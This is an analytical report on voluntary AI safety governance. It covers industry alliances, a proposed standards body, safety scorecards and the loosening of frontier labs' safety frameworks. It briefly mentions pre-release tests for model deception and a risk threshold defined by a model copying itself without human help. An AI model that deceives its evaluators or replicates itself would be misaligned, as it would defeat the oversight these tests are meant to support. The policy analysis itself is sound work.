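The alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and to start setting interim targets within 18 months for high-emission sectors such as oil, coal and steel. Governments were preparing for a major climate summit in Glasgow, and investors and the press were asking banks what they would do. More than 140 banks eventually joined.

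Republican officials in the United States saw the alliance as an attempt to deny the oil industry credit. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their involvement. The banks stayed in the alliance at the time, but after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, all six left within about a month of each other, starting with Goldman Sachs in early December and ending with JPMorgan in January. Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

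The remaining members voted in April 2025 to loosen the requirement that they align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Banks kept leaving, with HSBC going in July and Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In October the remaining members voted to shut the alliance down.

These events fit Bénabou and Tirole's account of norms. A bank that stayed out in 2022 was conspicuous, but each departure in 2025 made the next one less so. Leaving also became a way to please officials who could investigate a bank or withhold government business. Antitrust law added to the pressure, because a joint promise by competitors to restrict lending can look like collusion. A joint promise by AI developers to slow down could be challenged on the same grounds.

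It is less clear how much restraint disappeared with the alliance. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European loan records to compare banks with and without net-zero commitments. It found that banks with commitments did not cut credit to the polluting sectors they had targeted or finance more renewable energy. Many banks said when they left that they would keep their own climate goals. They may have found the alliance easy to leave partly because joining had changed their lending so little.

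### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a trade body for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports research and publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, much as INPO passes warnings between nuclear plants.

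The Forum does not inspect its members, grade them or penalise them for ignoring its guidance. Members can learn from one another, which could be valuable after a near miss, but the Forum itself imposes no consequences on a member whose risk-taking endangers the others.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed something much stronger, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

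Under the plan described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for deception and for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Most of the board would be independent, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The article contrasted this plan with the federal agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred, which would resemble the aviation regulator and have the power to block a release from its first day.

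The idea quickly attracted support. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. In September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

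Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected, accusing the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

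Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. According to the latest detailed reports, from late September, it was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was due to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the body's enforcement powers had not been settled.

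李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account, summarising the original reporting by The Information. The proposed safety body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group was still debating whether the body should test models itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations.

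| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Standards body, as planned in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US operator | Several leading developers | Three founders, with the rules for others undecided |
| Checks | Two-week visits, partly by peers | None | Outside tests before release; may also run its own |
| Ranking before rivals | Yes, in private | None | None reported |
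| Penalty | Dearer insurance, pressure on boards | None | Not settled |
| Regulator behind it | Yes, with power to close a plant | None | Federal oversight dropped |

### What the standards body would need

Without federal oversight, the plan no longer has what makes brokers obey FINRA, so it now looks more like Responsible Care with better tests. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) argues that evaluators need the leverage to make a developer whose model fails either fix it or keep it off the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies correct the problems testers find.

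The order that froze Anthropic's models showed that the federal government can stop a release, but it had no established rules for doing so, and companies can't prepare for an unwritten standard. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies the law to influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. But a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the value of releasing a frontier model a few weeks early, whereas the NRC could take away a company's income from a reactor until the company improved.

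Supporters can reasonably answer that INPO also had to build up its authority, and that a voluntary body that starts testing in 2027 is better than a perfect agency that Congress never creates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the design of a FINRA-style body would determine whether it worked. The founders could make several of the design decisions without a law. They could pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to companies. This would be useful almost immediately, because six companies have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They could also show every member's results to all the chief executives once a year.

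AI developers might even borrow INPO's use of peer reviewers. Elon Musk suggested in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies let their rivals test their models before release. A competitor's engineers would know where to look for problems and have a motive to look hard. They would also learn a great deal about the technology they were testing, which was hardly a problem with INPO's visiting engineers.

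Hassabis expects developers to want to take part because a "frontier" label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". He may be right, but the prestige would come from building a model powerful enough to need testing. INPO's rankings make executives compete over how well they run their plants, whereas a label given to every frontier model, however careless its developer, would give companies another reason to reach the frontier.

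Another weakness is that the tests take place in the 30 days before release, when the developer may already have used the finished model internally for months. INPO's teams watch people operate a reactor, because a badly run plant is dangerous even if its electricity never reaches a customer. To work more like INPO, the standards body would have to send people into the companies while they are training their models and using them for research.

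## Public scorecards and whether they change behaviour

No inspectorate like INPO visits AI developers yet. To compare the companies, outsiders mostly rely on scorecards, which academics and campaign groups compile from what the companies publish. The compilers hope a low grade will embarrass a company into doing better. Ratings have done this in other fields, but companies and governments have also found ways to raise a score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

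### Ratings in other fields

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred companies and their ratings from KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. In the early 2000s KLD extended its environmental ratings to many more companies, so Chatterji and Toffel could see how companies reacted to a first rating. Companies that got a poor rating then cut their toxic emissions more than those that got a better rating or none. The poorly rated companies responded most where improvement was cheap, and in heavily regulated industries, where a good reputation is worth more.

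The emissions figures came from a government register, not from KLD, so the companies seem to have done more than please the rater. But the ratings had two advantages: investors used them to choose stocks, and toxic emissions can be physically measured.

Governments respond to rankings too. From the mid-2000s the World Bank ranked countries by how easy it was to do business in them. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, combined data on countries' reforms with a survey experiment on professional investors and a case study of India. They found that governments responded to public ranking with reforms chosen to raise their rank. The ranking also affected how investors judged a country's prospects, which gave politicians a reason to care about it. India rose from 142nd in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019. But the bank assessed India only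 in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could improve its rank by concentrating on those two cities.

In 2021 the World Bank dropped its Doing Business ranking after investigators found that staff had altered the data for several countries. Under pressure from senior management, they had kept China in 78th place instead of letting it fall to 85th. The bank was negotiating an increase in its capital at the time and wanted China's support. Those being ranked have more reason to pressure the compilers when the ranking matters more to them.

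Health care report cards show that publishing a narrow measure can cause harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of individual surgeons' and hospitals' heart bypass patients. A surgeon could improve this rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. It found that after the report cards appeared, surgeons operated more on healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

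### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed test of whether AI companies kept the promises they made to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. Two members of the team separately scored all 16 signatories using evidence the companies published by the end of 2024. The two agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

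The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices suited the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everybody else. Every July signatory except Inflection, which scored 37%, belongs to the Forum, so the two comparisons largely separate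 the same companies. Neither shows that signing early or joining the Forum made a company more careful.

The lowest score was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored 0. These scores may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than weak security, because a company scored 0 on an indicator if the team found poor evidence or none, even though the commitments required public reporting under only one of their eight headings. If all 16 companies protected their weights equally well and only five described how, the scores would look much the same. The average also counts Palantir as 0, but a table in one version of the paper gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

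The highest score, 92% for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

The overall percentage also depends on how many indicators each promise produced. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and three cover protecting model weights, so full marks on reporting add more than twice as much to a company's score. Meta scored 67% overall despite scoring zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

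### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check, because each signatory had promised to publish a safety framework by a summit that opened on February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all sixteen original signatories that month. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Even the better frameworks had vague thresholds for when a risk was too high.

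The deadline clearly affected behaviour. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February. Grades could not have caused this, since the companies published before they were graded. A specific, dated promise to two governments seems to have been enough to get each company to produce a document.

Not every signatory met the deadline. xAI published only a draft that February, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve companies with published policies. Ten of them were among the sixteen companies that originally signed at Seoul. The other six original signatories were not on the list, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology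 Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run the longest series of scores. Their index counts how many of 100 kinds of information a developer discloses, from the data used to train a model to how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores between 12 and 54 for ten companies in 2023. The researchers hoped the comparison would motivate the companies to improve.

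Scores improved at first. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers six months later, and the average rose from 37 to 58. However, the researchers searched for information themselves in 2023, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. On average, companies released new information on about 17 indicators. This is strong evidence that the index caused disclosure, because the companies wrote the reports for it.

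*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest any company has received, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also added new companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of the fall could therefore come from a harder test and a different group of companies.

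Other evidence of a retreat doesn't depend on the average. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven, even though the researchers approached more companies. They used public information to score six important companies that didn't submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple also declined to take part but got no score, so declining can spare a company a bad one.

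The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's account of ordinary decency, in which people do just enough to avoid stigma.

IBM shows that ranking high for transparency is different from ranking high for caution. It had the best transparency score on record, but Wang and colleagues gave it 53% and found no public evidence that it attacked its own models to find their weaknesses. It was also among the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know where a model's training data came from, and it discloses that very well.

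### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, grades AI companies on safety as well as disclosure. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024) reported that in the institute's first index, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got D+ or lower. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

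The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, tests of the models and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and they could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

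The table sets the latest grades beside those in the *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
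| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July than in December, and only Meta scored higher. Most of the changes among the top companies are too small to mean much. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03, and one passage of the 2026 edition gives the company a C+. Between editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved within a year, although the company had no published safety framework at any point, so some of the movement probably reflects the graders.

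xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way. The company didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began. The experts also criticised it for reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, and found no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

The most serious finding of the 2026 edition is that the companies near the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. One expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable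 replacement.

### Better paperwork or better conduct?

Scorecards get companies to publish more. When Wan and colleagues sent companies draft scores from their index in 2025, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and the typical score rose by almost ten points. The index also led some companies to describe how they protect model weights, and eight of the 13 now do. Wang and colleagues had found no evidence of this for most of the companies they examined. These descriptions are useful to outsiders, but a company could write one without improving its security.

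The Future of Life Institute's recommendations have had some visible effect too. In December 2025 the institute urged Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so for the 2026 edition. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that it would soon publish its whistleblowing policy, and had done so by the following summer. Both changes were inexpensive, which fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies respond most where improvement costs little.

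A whistleblowing policy may also reveal little about how a company behaves. The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Recruits who compared only the written policies would have missed this.

Two of the index's six areas allow a more direct comparison between what companies write and what they do. The grade for safety frameworks depends mainly on what a company has written, while the grade for risk assessment covers tests it has carried out. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between December and July, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. For risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, and Meta was the only company to improve, from D to D+. The comparison is imperfect because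 the panel changed. Still, two companies got better marks for their frameworks in the same edition that criticised them for weakening their promise to pause. A framework can become longer and clearer about thresholds while committing the company to less.

The experts also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model. In such a trial, researchers measure how much more harm people could do with the model's help than without it. These trials are slow and expensive, and they might produce a result the company doesn't want.

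Even the better paperwork is hard to attribute to scorecards, because new laws arrived at the same time. The institute notes that companies expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. For example, Wan and colleagues report that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework after the European Union's code of practice for AI developers named it as a risk. A company that expects a regulator to ask for a document next year has a good reason to write it now, whatever its scorecard grade.

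Some of the worst-rated companies have hardly responded. Mistral fell short on the Seoul promise, had one of the lowest transparency scores in 2025 and came last in the 2026 safety index, where the experts said its leaders played down the risks of advanced AI. It still had no published framework. In Chatterji and Toffel's study, the companies with poor ratings improved most, but those ratings came from KLD, whose customers used them to decide where to invest. None of these AI scorecards is known to have an audience that acts on its grades in that way.

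### The companies' objections

Companies complain, with some justification, that the scorecards miss unpublished work. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the safety index did not account for all of its safety efforts. The Future of Life Institute largely concedes the point, acknowledging that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one and has to assume official reports are truthful. It leaves the protection of model weights out of the index because companies disclose so little about it, whereas Wang and colleagues score such non-disclosure as zero. Either choice can mislead. Leaving the subject out gives a careless company no reason to improve, and scoring non-disclosure as zero penalises a company that has good reasons for keeping quiet.

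Security is the best of those reasons for withholding information. Wang and colleagues accept that a full account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. But they argue that because each of their security indicators was met by at least one company, the others could probably reveal more without harm. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about protecting weights to earn the point for that indicator, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

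Other excuses for staying out of the transparency index were weaker. One company told the researchers that it wasn't really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. In December 2025, Reuters asked xAI about its grade in the safety index and received what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies."

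Companies and graders also disagree about what counts as keeping a promise. Meta said it had kept its commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting, but held that sharing had to go beyond public information. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues accept that the White House wrote some promises too vaguely to score with confidence, and that others made little sense for companies that hardly train models. They recommend more precise commitments, and praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its promises to its actions, which makes its claims easier to check.

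The graders' own interests also matter, given what happened at the World Bank. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they filled in its survey and whether they endorsed a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and said that they had finalised all the scores beforehand and that another team member had reviewed his work. Nobody has shown that such ties distorted a grade, but the field is small, and the companies being graded are also its most attractive employers.

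A harder problem is that candour can lower a company's standing. In the 2026 safety index, OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, disclosing that some of this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then advised OpenAI, and no other company, to assess risks before broad internal use, although outsiders can't tell whether any of the others test earlier.

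## How safety frameworks spread and were later loosened

In the summer of 2023 no AI developer had a published safety framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve did. Reputation seems to have helped these documents spread, but it did much less to preserve their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle safely.

### What Anthropic first promised

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of something like a biological attack, or show early signs of being able to copy itself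 without human help. Anthropic listed the security it would need before training a level 3 model and the safeguards it would need before releasing one.

Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. To leave a margin for error, it aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that had just passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training.

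Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading for a global catastrophe, and even then it would consult governments.

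In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressing the British government's plans, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. But its board could change the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to protect its public mission. Outsiders who disliked a change could do little except think less of the company.

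### Why other companies followed

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, and the Korean company Naver that summer. Meta published its framework in February 2025, almost 17 months after Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs within days of Meta's, and xAI finished its own in August 2025.

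Anthropic (2026) credits its own example, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. The content of the frameworks is better evidence of imitation than their timing. The early ones share an if-then structure, in which a dangerous ability triggers a stricter safeguard. Anthropic notes that some companies also copied its classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with biological weapons.

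Some of the resemblance between the companies' policies comes from shared advice. The idea for these policies came from ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, which Anthropic thanked for "substantial advice" in 2023. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also acknowledges METR's proposal. Two companies that take advice from the same people will produce similar policies even if neither cares what the other thinks. The British government was also encouraging developers to write such policies before its summit in November 2023. Rivalry for esteem may have made the companies more willing to listen to both, but it was not the only influence, even at the start.

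The Seoul deadline explains the timing of most later adoptions better than imitation does. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could have copied Anthropic more than a year earlier, but they waited until the last week before the deadline. A company that wanted to be admired for caution had no reason to wait that long.

The effect of expected regulation is harder to separate from that of the deadline. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required large developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it that September. Most of the frameworks appeared several months after the veto, which suggests that fear of the bill was not the main motive. But the European Union's AI Act had become law by then, so developers still had a reason to prepare for regulation. Regulation more clearly influenced what happened next. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice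 around the end of July 2025 and published its final framework about three weeks later.

These pressures had little effect in China, where Zhipu missed the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed safety commitments from a domestic industry alliance in December 2024, but these did not set thresholds at which a company would stop. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, which published one with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Chinese developers look for approval mainly from their own government and customers, who probably cared little about an American competitor's good reputation in San Francisco.

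### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic began revising its policy a year after publishing it. It had reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls, which it lists on its policy page. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed with the sixfold margin in mind. The company judged that none of this had made its models appreciably more dangerous.

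Admitting specific faults is the kind of candour that protected people from being seen as hypocrites in Jordan and colleagues' experiments. But Anthropic also changed the rules it had failed to follow. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not yet support such an exact figure. In March 2025 the company withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

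In May 2025, the same month it first activated its level 3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that a few employees capable of theft would not significantly affect the risk, which may well be right. But a company is most likely to conclude that a requirement is unnecessary when the requirement is about to apply. Defenders can reply that nobody can tell how a rule works before trying to follow it, and that Anthropic published each of these changes.

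The most important revision was in footnote 17 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But in the footnote, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

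In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research group GovAI, trace this escape clause to the second version of the policy. So for 16 months, Anthropic received credit for a firm promise that it had already made conditional. Williams and Freund think that many readers took the promise as binding and that the company failed to correct them. Research on moral nuance suggests that an absolute stance earns more esteem than a qualified one. If so, Anthropic had little incentive to correct its readers.

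### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI put a similar exception in a more visible place. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, 2025, set two capability thresholds. OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model had "Critical" capability, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development.

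When OpenAI announced the new version, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would then announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

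The duty to announce is valuable because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard. The other conditions would still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. It could probably meet the condition about overall risk too, since the public would already be exposed to the rival's model and a second one might add little. A third company could then make the same argument, and a fourth, and each would be right that its own model added little risk.

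Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position to the clause two months earlier, when it revised its framework to describe certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

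| Date | Framework | What the company could do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Do without some safeguards that other developers had not adopted |
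| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Adjust its requirements after meeting four conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Go ahead without the strongest safeguards, unless it had a clear lead or all its close rivals had them |

### Anthropic's rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are far more ambitious and include security strong enough to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights. In the latest revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

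Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar expense, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

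"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute usually improves ninefold in a year, it would improve 81-fold in a doubled year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test would not apply if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down by as much, since progress might then continue at the same rate.

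Anthropic has much less reason to break the new promise. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a longer lead can take more precautions without falling behind, and version 3.0 requires a delay mostly when the lead is long. The old promise applied however close the competition was, so it could have been hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". This means it gave up the old promise before having to choose whether to keep it.

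Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. A study by the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

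Anthropic had also expected that if a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that newer models appear before they end. A pause based on such evidence might have looked like a false alarm.

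Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. A stricter promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest.

In place of the lost commitment, Anthropic now publishes two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as research projects on unusually strong security, and the company grades its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are overall and why it has decided to go ahead despite the risks. They can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, which customers cannot otherwise judge. At least 200 employees see unredacted versions, and the trust can ask for an outside review.

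### Did the promises do anything?

The safeguards for level 3 are the strongest evidence that the old policy restrained Anthropic. The policy required the company to guard against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic developed better classifiers to comply. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, stressed how much effort these protections had taken. They remain in place, and version 3.0 commits the company to keeping them whatever its rivals do.

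This account comes from Anthropic, which might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal. But it suggests that an internal deadline can be useful even when outsiders can't enforce it. Anthropic also judged the burden of the safeguards reasonable. The policy worked where compliance was manageable, and the company rewrote it before reaching the levels where compliance might have meant stopping. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's distinction between ordinary decency and heroism rather well.

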